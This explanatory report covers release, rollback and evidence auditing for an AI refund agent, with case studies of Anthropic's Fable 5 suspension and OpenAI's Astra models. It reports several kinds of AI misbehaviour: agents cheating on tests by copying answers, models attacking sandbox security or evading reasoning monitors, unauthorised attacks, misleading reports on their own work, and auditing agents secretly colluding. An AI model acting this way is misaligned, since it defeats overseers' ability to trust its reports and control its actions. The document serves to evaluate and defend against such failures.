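Reclaiming money is hardest to justify when a customer has acted on what the agent told her. Suppose the agent wrongly approves a refund for a heater and tells the customer to throw the heater away. If she does, and the retailer later reclaims the refund, she has neither the heater nor the money. It would be fairer to let her keep the refund.

Other agents can rely on a mistake too. If the refund agent records 500 heaters as faulty, a purchasing agent may cancel the next delivery from the supplier. Correcting the stock record won't bring back that delivery. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) tracks which steps depend on others, notifies the dependent ones when a step fails and then rolls back only the affected part. *DART* (2026) covers cases where later work must stay in place, and permits a rollback only if it preserves that work. Both approaches work only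 when the dependency is recorded in the software. If the supplier has already sold the heaters to someone else, for example, the retailer's log would not include that sale.

### Delaying or limiting what cannot be undone

The retailer can do more about irreversible actions before they happen than afterwards. It could hold each refund for 24 hours before paying it. If the engineer stopped a full release of the candidate after six hours, all 160 extra wrong refunds would still be unpaid, and staff could cancel them. With a two-hour hold, staff could cancel only the 53 or so from the last two hours. Customers with valid claims would wait longer, and the email shouldn't promise a payment that staff may cancel. IT Brew describes a similar arrangement at a cleaning company, where a second agent puts new records in temporary storage so that an employee can catch duplicates or overwritten data.

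The daily spending limits in the canary plan cap payment losses even if nobody notices the fault, but they don't limit emails or the disclosure of addresses, which need their own controls.

Approval before an irreversible action is the strongest protection, but it can require a lot of work. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs. A gate that let through only actions it classed as harmless or exactly restorable would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. At that rate, the retailer would need about 63,000 approvals a day. Its conversations differ from those runs, but it would clearly have to limit approval to actions such as refunds above 100 euros and emails to a new address.

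Someone also has to decide which actions are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi's draft list puts 115 of 536 tools in the least reversible of five classes. Those 115 are more than half of the tools that do more than read data. These ratings are uncertain. One of the two researchers reviewed a sample of 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and agreed with the draft on only 75. Of the other 73, 67 received a less reversible rating. The draft classed 31 tools in the sample as exactly restorable, but the reviewer gave that rating to only two. Operators should therefore test any claim that a tool is reversible.

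Rollback should be tested before the release. *POLAR* (2026) criticises systems such as STRATUS because people can audit their undo path only after the agent has acted. *POLAR* would work out the undo path before the agent acts, so that the system could reject any action without an adequate one.

### When the old version is gone

Even the easiest part of a rollback, switching the configuration, fails if the old version no longer exists. A provider may retire the incumbent's model during the canary or during the 30 days the retailer keeps the incumbent ready. The retailer should check the model's retirement date before the canary starts, and stop relying on that version well before that date.

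A model can also become unavailable without notice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the company received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

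Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government imposed the controls because it had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass the model's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argues that weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5 for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days offline.

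Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a retailer that was trying Fable 5 as a candidate could return to an older Claude model, but one that had already made it the incumbent and dismantled the previous configuration had nothing tested to fall back on. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a classifier, a program that blocks risky requests, which also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Blocked requests went to another model, Opus 4.8, so a customer who had tested a coding agent on 10 June needed to test it again in July.

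The Fable 5 case also shows how completely a company can withdraw a model it hosts. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can delete only its own copy. Other people can still run and share theirs, so a laboratory needs enough evidence of safety before it publishes weights. This benefits the retailer if it runs the incumbent on its own copy of the weights, because no provider can then retire or quietly change the model.

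### What a rehearsed rollback plan must contain

The retailer should write its plan before the canary and keep it somewhere that doesn't depend on the agent. The plan needs:

- The conditions for stopping, who may stop the agent, and how long staff have to dismiss an alarm before a program stops it for them.
- The exact version to restore, including its model, memory rules and permissions, with a recent test showing that it still works.
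- A second option if that version is unavailable, such as another tested model or enough staff to handle urgent claims.
- Instructions for conversations in progress, since the incumbent may not understand a half-finished task.
- A list of every tool, with its undo, its compensating action or the words "cannot be undone".
- A log that identifies every affected customer, record and payment, and separates the candidate's changes from everyone else's.
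- The order of the compensating actions, an idempotency key for each, a limit on their total value and a person who decides when to let a mistake stand.
- The people, suppliers and other agents that the retailer must notify, with a draft message to customers.
- The person who may restart the agent, and the evidence that person needs.

A rehearsal should include cases that make rollback difficult. The retailer could create a wrong refund in a test account, lose the confirmation, edit the same order afterwards and make the old model unavailable. Staff should record when they noticed the fault, when the last wrong action took effect and when they finished correcting the records. If the rehearsal takes six hours and the retailer planned for one, it has to reduce the candidate's share of traffic or its spending limit before the release.

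## Whether automatically produced evidence can be trusted

The rollback plan relies on a log of every payment, and the release decision relies on test results, scores and summaries. Programs and agents now produce most of this material. At the retailer, one program runs the test cases, a language model scores the answers, and another model condenses thousands of conversations into the summary that the refunds manager reads before she signs. Nobody could do this by hand for 40,000 conversations a day, so the retailer has to use automatic evidence and needs a way to check whether it is true.

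Compliance work is moving in the same direction. Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how agents could help a cloud company obtain authorisation under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. The agents would collect evidence, scan for vulnerabilities and assemble the security plan, which officials and independent assessors would then review. Financial auditors already use automated tools, but may not know how well they work. Britain's Financial Reporting Council looked at the six largest audit firms and found no formal monitoring of how these tools affect the quality of audits, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*

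### Wrong scores and missing records

An evaluator can favour the agent it scores. Lonkar's calibration measures this bias, but only if the reference procedure doesn't share it. In *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), a single language model judged recorded runs by five models, whose average scores ranged from 22.6 to 95.1 out of 100. The judge was one of the five, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. A model that overlooks a malicious instruction while doing a task may overlook it again when it judges the run. The retailer should therefore not compare two candidates using a judge built on the same model as one of them.

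A label can also mean less than its name suggests. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents a calculator that returned a wrong number in about 15% of calls. A program then labelled each run by whether the agent had checked the calculator's result. It counted any repeated calculation as a check, so an agent stuck in a loop got credit for checking. An agent that recognised a wrong number and explained the error got no credit unless it also repeated the calculation.

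The program agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 runs, or 83%. But the reviewer had found no check in 75 of the 81, so a program that always answered "no check" would have agreed more often. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.29. Two other people, who labelled runs without seeing the program's answers, also reached only 0.29 with each other, so part of the problem is that people disagree about what counts as a check. If the retailer requires its agent to check the order price before paying, it has to define a check precisely. Otherwise an agent could look up the price, ignore it and still pass.

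The measuring tool may change between two releases. Adeniji and colleagues revised a second program, which decided whether a wrong number had affected the agent's later work. On the same stored runs of one model, the new version reduced the undecided cases from 56 to 6 out of 155, although the agent had not changed. Suppose the retailer scored the incumbent with an evaluator that finds 80% of wrong refunds, and the candidate with an improved one that finds 95%. If both agents make wrong refunds in 0.4% of conversations, the incumbent's measured rate is 0.32% and the candidate's is 0.38%, so the candidate appears almost a fifth worse. Making the evaluator less sensitive would be more dangerous, because it could hide a real decline.

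Even a genuine record may cover only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite measurements by Certisyn, a verification company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses. Certisyn excluded 82 of them because its program might have read only part of the content. For 74 of these, the program had received exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. A hash of such a file is correct but covers only the beginning of the content. The retailer would have the same problem if its logging service kept only the first 20 messages of each conversation. Records of the longest disputes would then omit the end, where the agent decides whether to pay.

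Finally, someone may alter a record after it is made. An engineer with access to the log server could delete the conversations that make the candidate look bad, and someone reading the remaining log might not notice.

### Runs in which the agent cheated or never finished

Suppose the retailer gives the candidate 1,000 test claims and it gets 900 right, but for 60 of those it opens a file of expected answers and copies them. The incumbent gets 870 of the same claims right without copying any answers.

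| How the retailer treats the 60 runs | Candidate's score | Compared with the incumbent's 87% |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as successes | 900 of 1,000, or 90.0% | Better |
| Leaves them out | 840 of 940, or 89.4% | Better |
| Counts them as failures | 840 of 1,000, or 84.0% | Worse |

The first treatment is the hardest to defend, because the agent won't have a file of answers when it deals with real customers. The second assumes that the candidate would have done as well on those 60 claims as on the others, but the candidate may have looked for the file because those claims were hard. The third assumes that the candidate would have got all 60 wrong. The retailer can avoid guessing by removing the file and repeating the 60 claims. It should also record the copying as a separate fault, since an agent that opens files it shouldn't might do the same with customers' orders.

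In June 2026, METR, a research group that tests AI models, measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR reported three figures, each based on a different way of treating runs in which the model had cheated, and did not regard them as robust. Anyone who quotes one of these figures should therefore state how such runs were treated. An operator should set this rule before the test, along with its metrics and thresholds.

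Unfinished runs raise a similar question. In a chemistry test by Adeniji and colleagues, one model scored 52% across all runs, but 97% without the runs that the server mishandled. The server had returned some of the model's requests for tools as plain text, so the tools never ran. It seems fair to leave these runs out when measuring what the model can do. But if the retailer would use the same faulty server for its customers, 52% is closer to what they would experience. In the arithmetic test, another model answered 83% of all problems correctly, but 95% of those it finished. Most of its unfinished runs had hit the step limit, which might be a fault in the agent or a sign that the limit was too low. The retailer should report both percentages and the reason each run ended.

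### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

The simplest protection against a false report is to take the evidence from somewhere the agent can't write. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a testing system called HarnessAudit on this principle. It works in three phases:

1. Before the run, the system sets up simulated services, gives each agent its permissions and prepares a hidden set of rules for the audit. It also adds decoys, such as a plausible file that the agent has no permission to open.
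2. During the run, it logs every tool call, every use of a resource and every message between agents, and it records the state of the services before and after. It gives no scores yet.
3. After the run, it loads the hidden rules and compares them with the logs.

Liu and colleagues tested ten agent configurations on 210 tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and online retail. The agents couldn't see the rules while they worked, so they couldn't adapt their behaviour to them, and their own accounts of what they did didn't count as evidence. Completing a task was a poor guide to whether an agent had behaved safely along the way. Violations accumulated in longer runs, and most involved access to resources or information passed between agents. An evaluator that read only the final answers would have missed them.

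The retailer should similarly collect evidence from the refund service, the order database and the email server. It should also store its evaluation rules where the agent can't read them.

A record kept outside the agent's reach may still be weak if someone else had a reason to falsify it. In *RAILS* (2026), de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan describe their company's proposed system for deciding whether an agent has done what it was paid to do. The system sorts evidence by source into six classes, ranked by strength, except that witness statements and outside receipts are not ranked against each other.

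| Class of evidence | Example for a refund of 40 euros |
|---|---|
| The agent's own report | A message from the agent that it has paid the customer |
| The agent's report with its signature | The same message, now clearly from this agent but not necessarily true |
| A witness's signed statement | A statement by an employee who watched the payment go through |
| A receipt from an outside system with no interest in the result | The bank's confirmation |
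| A record from protected hardware | A log entry from a computer that can prove which program was running |
| A mathematical proof | A proof that the program calculated the amount correctly |

The parties to a job agree on a minimum class of evidence before the work starts, and no significant payment may rest on anything weaker. If a bank receipt reaches the retailer only as a sentence in the agent's report, it counts as the agent's report, because the agent could have changed it. An evaluator's verdict is only as strong as the weakest evidence it relied on.

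Under this rule, a verdict based on both a witness and a bank receipt drops to the class of a signed report by the agent, because that is the highest class below both. Most auditors would consider the two together stronger than either alone. The system also depends on evaluators honestly declaring what evidence they used. *RAILS* is a specification and reports no experiment in support of its ranking, but the retailer can apply the main idea without adopting the rest, by deciding that no claim about money may rest on the agent's messages alone.

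Malkapuram and colleagues propose a log that reveals whether old entries have been changed. Agents and officials sign each action and add it to the log, which accepts only new entries. The log regularly publishes a signed hash that depends on every earlier entry, so changing an old entry also changes the hash. The researchers conclude that agents could not fabricate evidence without being detected. That is too strong, because an agent can still record a false scan result, and the log would show only that the entry had not been changed since.

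### Grading the auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that the traditional view of auditor independence isn't enough for AI agents, and that independence needs three separate grades, each from 0 to 3. Traditionally, independence has depended on people and money, and professional codes treat it as something an auditor either has or lacks.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What does it share with the audited agent? | Who could falsify the records unnoticed? |
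|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent |
| 1 | A second team with the same management | A different version of the model, but some of the same tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or a provider, but not the agent |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most the same cloud; the model family, supplier and tools differ | A provider that invents a record before signing it |
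| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access | No component that learned from data, and no shared route to the data | Only someone who defeats the protected hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved good report needs to defeat only one protection. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets an overall grade of 0 if it uses the audited company's model and relies on the agent's account of itself. Suppose the retailer's internal auditor uses a scoring model from the same family as the refund agent, with the same version, prompts and tools, and reads the provider's logs. The three grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the overall grade is 0. If the auditor switches to another supplier's model and tools, the second grade rises to 2 and the overall grade rises to 1.

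The audit itself has seven steps:

1. List the agent's identities, tools, permissions and memory, and do the same for any agent that helps with the audit.
2. Establish who deploys, pays, hosts and can instruct each side. This determines the grade for control.
3. Compare the models, tools, safeguards and hosting of the two sides as they actually run. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a safeguard program that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off, so a list of product names isn't enough. If a supplier won't disclose these details, the grade for sharing can't exceed 1.
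4. Collect the records on which the conclusion will rest, and grade each one. The weakest load-bearing record, meaning one without which the conclusion would not stand, determines the grade for records.
5. Test the agent's behaviour with a system that doesn't share all of its components.
6. Have a named person give the opinion, with authority to withhold it. An AI system may find evidence and suggest explanations, but may not issue the opinion.
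7. Report the opinion with all three grades and, where someone has measured them, the share of faults that the auditor finds and how often it raises a false alarm.

In the fourth step, the auditor also notes each record's declared scope: whether the observation finished, which cases it was drawn from, and what was left out and why. A record without this information can support conclusions only about the part it covers. Noting the scope would have prevented anyone from treating Certisyn's truncated files as complete, which a signature could not do.

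Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the lowest-grade rule against alternatives in a mathematical model with all 64 combinations of grades. The average grade overstated the audit's protection in 92% of combinations, while the lowest grade did so in 27%. The lowest grade can also mislead, so a buyer should ask for all three grades. In the model, an internal team with grades 1, 3 and 3 found more faults in its worst case than an external firm with 2, 2 and 2, although the team's overall grade was lower.

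### How much a second auditor adds

A company that doubts its evaluator can add more evaluators and take a vote, which works well if their mistakes are unrelated. If each evaluator independently misses 10% of faults, two evaluators will both miss a given fault 1% of the time, and three will all miss it 0.1% of the time.

Evaluators from the same model family share a training history, and perhaps tools and safeguards too. Call the probability that a shared component makes all of them miss a fault γ. Otherwise, each evaluator misses the fault independently with probability q. The chance that one evaluator misses a fault is

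p = γ + (1 − γ)q

and the chance that all k evaluators miss it is

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

As k grows, qᵏ shrinks towards zero and the expression approaches γ, the rate of common-mode failure, so adding evaluators from the same family cannot bring the miss rate below γ. If p is 10% and shared components cause nine-tenths of the misses, γ is 9% and q is about 1.1%. One evaluator then misses 10% of faults, two together miss 9.01% and a hundred together miss 9.00%.

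The idea comes from the engineering of backup systems, where two pumps are less useful if the same flood can stop both. It also applies to software whose developers share no code. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to one specification. The programs failed together far more often than expected by chance.

A measurement from 2026 gives an idea of the size of the effect. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which Ghanem and Al-Bander also cite, found that nine language-model judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. With a correlation of ρ between any two judges' mistakes, n judges are worth

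n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. For nine judges to be worth two, ρ has to be about 0.44. At that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3. The nine came from seven different model families, so buying models from several suppliers clearly doesn't make their mistakes independent.

The height of the floor is much less certain. If each judge misses 10% of faults, a correlation of 0.44 is consistent with a floor anywhere from zero to 4.6%. Taiko Toeda, who replicated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, pointed out that some faults may be harder to find than others. In one such model with the same correlation, nine judges together would miss only 0.94% of faults, and adding more judges would keep reducing that figure. Also, Kohli's judges scored answers rather than carrying out audits. A floor is most plausible for faults with a clear common cause, such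 as a hidden instruction that deceives every model in a family.

Ghanem and Al-Bander use these formulas to compare audits of an imaginary agent that checks invoices. The table gives the probability that an audit finds and reports a fault that the agent missed. In the last kind of fault, the audited agent and the auditing agent secretly cooperate to suppress a finding.

| Audit | Grades | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret cooperation |
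|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team; same model family; provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| External firm; same model family; tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Internal team; different model and fixed rules; protected hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| External firm; different model and fixed rules; protected hardware | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |

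Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the 5.9% and the 77% to 90% from parameters they chose, which they call "declared", not from measurements. They assumed, for example, that shared causes account for 90% of the misses by an auditing agent from the same family, which leaves it a 9.9% chance of finding a fault that the first agent missed. They also assumed that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, which reduces the 9.9% to 5.9%. Under other plausible values, the 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. With a less generous assumption about the best audit, its weakest result falls from 77.3% to 45.8%. The model also leaves out anything that the human auditors might discover on their own.

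The two zeros in the first row don't depend on those percentages, because the model assumes that an auditor can't discover these two kinds of fault from logs that someone could have rewritten. In practice, an employee might discover them by comparing the invoices with the bank statements.

If the assumptions are roughly right, the retailer would gain more by giving its own auditor an unrelated model and better records than by hiring an outside firm that uses the refund agent's model. Where an ordinary program can check refunds against order prices, the retailer doesn't need a model for the check, and persuasive language won't affect the result. But if the program gets the price through the same connection as the agent, a fault in that connection will give both the wrong price. Both may also repeat a mistake in the refund policy that the retailer's staff used to configure them.

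### Tests of the checkers

The most direct way to find out what an evaluator misses is to give it evidence with known faults. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) did this for a system that tests agents in software that changes during a task. For example, a clinic might move an appointment after the agent has read its location. If the agent books the wrong place, the agent may be at fault, or the change may have happened too early, or the updated page may never have reached the agent. The system therefore checks whether a run was valid before it checks whether the agent succeeded.

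In the first trial, another AI model prepared 28 test records, of which 18 were corrupted and ten were intact. Three checking programs produced very different results:

- a program that worked out the agent's result again gave the expected verdict in all 28 cases
- a program that checked again whether the run was valid did so in 24
- a program that replayed the original evaluator's own checks did so in only ten.

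The third result suggests that running the retailer's evaluator a second time can be a poor way to confirm its score, since the rerun repeats whatever the evaluator overlooks. The perfect score in the first line is also less reassuring than it seems. In a second trial with 26 corrupted records, the program that worked out the results would, on its own, have accepted ten of them as clean. The full set of checks accepted none, catching 24 and giving no verdict on the other two.

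In the hardest trial, an outside AI agent designed the corruptions and wrote the program that produced them. The full set of checks caught 25 of 39 corrupted records, accepted 12 as clean, and wrongly rejected three of 16 intact ones. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the agent's expected verdicts, but they kept the original results as the headline. The corruptions differed between trials, so the drop in the share caught, from 92% to 64%, isn't a controlled comparison. It is still a good reason to have someone outside the team choose the planted faults, because people who build a checker tend to think of the faults it already covers. Kadu and colleagues also found 11 defects in the system while developing it, seven of which were present when earlier runs received their verdicts.

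The work of people who use auditing agents needs checking too. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people look for faults in shopping assistants, with and without AI agents. The agents suggested attacks, pointed out possible failures and drafted the reports. With their help, the average success rate of attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks. The retailer would lose this large benefit if it banned such tools. But the auditors often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with few changes, so a person's name on a report doesn't show that they reached its conclusion independently.

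The same thing can happen to careful researchers. In the study by Adeniji and colleagues, the first reviewer could see the automatic labels and confirmed all of them in a single step for 67 of 90 runs. The researchers note that this favours agreement, so the two later reviewers worked without the labels.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who would have to act on such reports. The practitioners wanted to know which areas the audit had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a repair. They also regarded the auditing agents as systems that someone has to maintain and evaluate. Four people are too few to represent the profession, but their last point follows from everything above. If the retailer lets anyone change the evaluator in its refund agent's release gate, such a change can decide which versions of the agent pass.

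### An audit of the refund agent's evidence

At the end of the first live stage, the retailer has evidence from about 2,800 conversations with the candidate. Before it relies on this evidence, the internal auditor can check it in a few days:

1. Save a copy of the evidence, with the version of every program that produced it. For the evaluator, this includes the model, the prompt and the rules that it actually loaded.
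2. Reconcile the totals in the evidence with those in the refund service and the bank statement.
3. Draw a random sample of conversations from the server's own list, after the evidence is complete.
4. Judge each one from the original messages, order and payment, without seeing the automatic score. Then compare the two.
5. Plant known faults among copies of real cases, and count how many the evaluator finds.
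6. If the evaluator has changed since the last release, score the incumbent's stored conversations again with the new version.
7. Read every run that someone left out, and check the reason.

The auditor reconciles the records early because sampling the evidence can't reveal records missing from it. Suppose the refund service lists 412 refunds for the week, worth 11,870 euros, while the evidence contains 405, worth 11,590 euros. The auditor traces the seven missing refunds and discovers that the logging program writes an entry only when a payment confirmation arrives. When a confirmation is lost, the agent may try again and pay twice, so the evidence omits the most suspicious refunds even though every entry in it is correct.

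The sample size is calculated the same way as for severe failures in a canary. If 2% of the records contain a fault, a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Checking that many at five minutes each takes about 12 hours. If the auditor finds one wrong record, they should look for its cause, and would need to check 236 records in total, with no second error, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%.

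The sample has to be random, and the team that produced the evidence must not choose it or know it in advance. The auditor should judge the stored conversations again rather than ask the agent to repeat them, because a different answer on a second run does not prove that someone falsified the first. Adeniji and colleagues ran 432 arithmetic problems twice with the same model and settings, and in 34 of them only one of the two answers was correct.

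A sample with no wrong refunds can't show whether the evaluator would recognise one. If 0.4% of conversations contain a wrong refund, there is a 55% chance that a sample of 149 contains none. An evaluator that marked every refund as correct would then agree with the auditor every time. The auditor can avoid this problem by planting a known number of faults. Suppose the auditor adds 50 wrong refunds and 50 correct ones, and the evaluator finds 45 of the wrong ones. Its true detection rate is probably between 78% and 97%.

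The 50 correct refunds matter as much as the wrong ones, because an evaluator can find every fault by rejecting everything. If it wrongly rejects one of the 50, its false alarm rate is about 2%, though such a small test makes that estimate very uncertain. At full release, that rate would produce about 800 false alarms a day. The same evaluator would correctly flag about 144 of the day's 160 wrong refunds, so staff would have to review six or seven flagged conversations to find one real mistake.

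The planted faults should also include faults in the records. Someone outside the evaluator's team could delete a payment from a copy of the log, cut off the end of a conversation, attach a test result from an older version or change an amount after the event. If the audit misses the deleted payment, the auditor can't rely on the reconciliation either.

The auditor's report gives the three grades for independence, the detection and false-alarm rates, and the scope of the records. If the evaluator is unreliable but the stored conversations are complete, the retailer can repair the evaluator and rescore both versions without involving more customers. If conversations are missing or cut short, the retailer has to repeat that part of the canary.

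## Whether sign-off changes what is released

When the refunds manager receives the auditor's report, she can approve the new agent, refuse it or ask for more evidence. Suppose that in the past year she approved all 50 releases that passed the automatic tests. The retailer would have released the same versions without her. The engineers may have prepared better evidence because she had to sign, or her signature may only have given the company someone to blame.

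### What surveys of software teams found

The best-known evidence against outside approval comes from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. For *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, Forsgren, Smith and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 people who work in software. Respondents estimated how often their team released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how long it took to restore service after a failure, and what share of changes caused failures. Teams that needed a senior manager or a committee to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely as others to be in the lowest-performing group. The researchers also found no evidence that more formal approval went with fewer failed changes.

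These are correlations between people's own estimates, collected at one point in time. A bank with old, fragile software may release slowly and also require approval, without either causing the other. A company may introduce approval because its releases keep failing. In the share of failed changes, a brief outage counts the same as a disclosed home address, so the survey can't show whether approvers prevent rare, severe harm.

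Even so, the finding should concern the retailer, because the refunds manager is more like DORA's outside approver than a colleague who reads the code. DORA recommends review by colleagues, supported by automated tests. It also found that teams did better when people clearly understood how to get a change approved.

### Approving what the machine recommends

A manager who receives a program's verdict may stop looking for faults herself, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that announced events. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65%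 of the time, although the researchers had told them the gauges were always right.

In a later experiment by the same researchers, however, students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors. Having to answer for a decision can therefore make people more careful, but they also need something to check the machine against, so the refunds manager needs to read original conversations as well as scores.

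Anthropic's post on Claude Code's auto mode (2026) reports that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. Those users approve single actions, such as running a command, often many times an hour, while the refunds manager approves a release perhaps once a week. The figure also doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the requests may be harmless. To judge that, Anthropic would need to know how often users approve harmful requests.

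Elish (2019) focuses more on what happens after an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the rest. The nearest human takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. Elish argues that the pilots took much of the blame for a failure that also involved the automation and how it had changed their work.

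Although the refunds manager has days to decide and the pilots had minutes, she has little more control than they did if the engineers choose what she reads, the finance director sets the launch date, and the provider can change the model after she signs.

### How OpenAI held back Astra

OpenAI's decisions about its Astra models in 2026 are evidence that a company can refuse a release when refusing is expensive. OpenAI's framework defined a Critical level of cyber capability in April 2025. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

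The company then took these steps:

- On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.
- On 18 August a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold while OpenAI moved them to more secure systems.
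- On 1 September it declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains.
- On 3 September it began the release, but reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

OpenAI acted on a suspicion on 7 August without waiting for proof. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the training pause that summer as the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. It was also costly. Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026) reports that the release slipped by some weeks and that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* adds that the restrictions would also block some legitimate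 work to repair weaknesses.

The restriction limited access to the model but did not end it. On 5 November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, which is built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers of its programme for authorised security work.

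Under OpenAI's published procedure, an advisory group makes a recommendation and the chief executive or his delegate decides. But the company's posts about Astra don't name an approver, so the case shows that an organisation can hold back a model, but not that one person's sign-off changed the outcome. OpenAI was also under pressure after its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and it might have been less cautious without that incident.

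### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could read many of OpenAI's results before or at the release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. With safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

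OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that, when testers told it to, Astra could sometimes evade the programs that monitor its written reasoning. That monitoring was one of the safeguards for the release, so OpenAI knowingly accepted a weakness in it, much as the refunds manager accepts a known failure in a waiver. Because OpenAI disclosed this, readers could at least see the risk it had accepted and argue with the choice.

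They could not repeat the tests on the company's own systems, and Forlini reports that OpenAI declined to name the organisations with full access. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to explain which tests it had built after training. It also added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. Both points would have been useful to someone deciding on 3 September whether to use Astra.

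OpenAI found Astra far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. But the UK government's AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, Astra was more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks through other companies' software, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The tests differed, so both results may be right. Together they are a good reason not to let the developer choose all the tests.

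### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Mint, the model was less honest about its actions and asked permission less often than its predecessor, and it sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

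The model had also improved in one respect, because it gave up less often when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, and Mint reports that the company had to choose between persistence and restraint. No test can determine how much persistence is worth one unauthorised action, so somebody had to decide. The timing alone would have favoured approving the release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, notes that the announcement came just before OpenAI's developer conference, where the company has presented new products in the past.

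This is stronger evidence than the first Astra case that a refusal can change what customers receive, because OpenAI never released that version. Jain explained the decision publicly, but that doesn't show who made it. The news reports also don't give the model's scores or the scores it needed.

The missing pass mark became important seven weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before its rival Anthropic was due to go public, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how that model reported on its work.

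GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, and failing to mention an obstacle may be less serious than falsely claiming to have finished a task. But without the pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the old standard or OpenAI relaxed it.

### Standards that OpenAI wrote for itself

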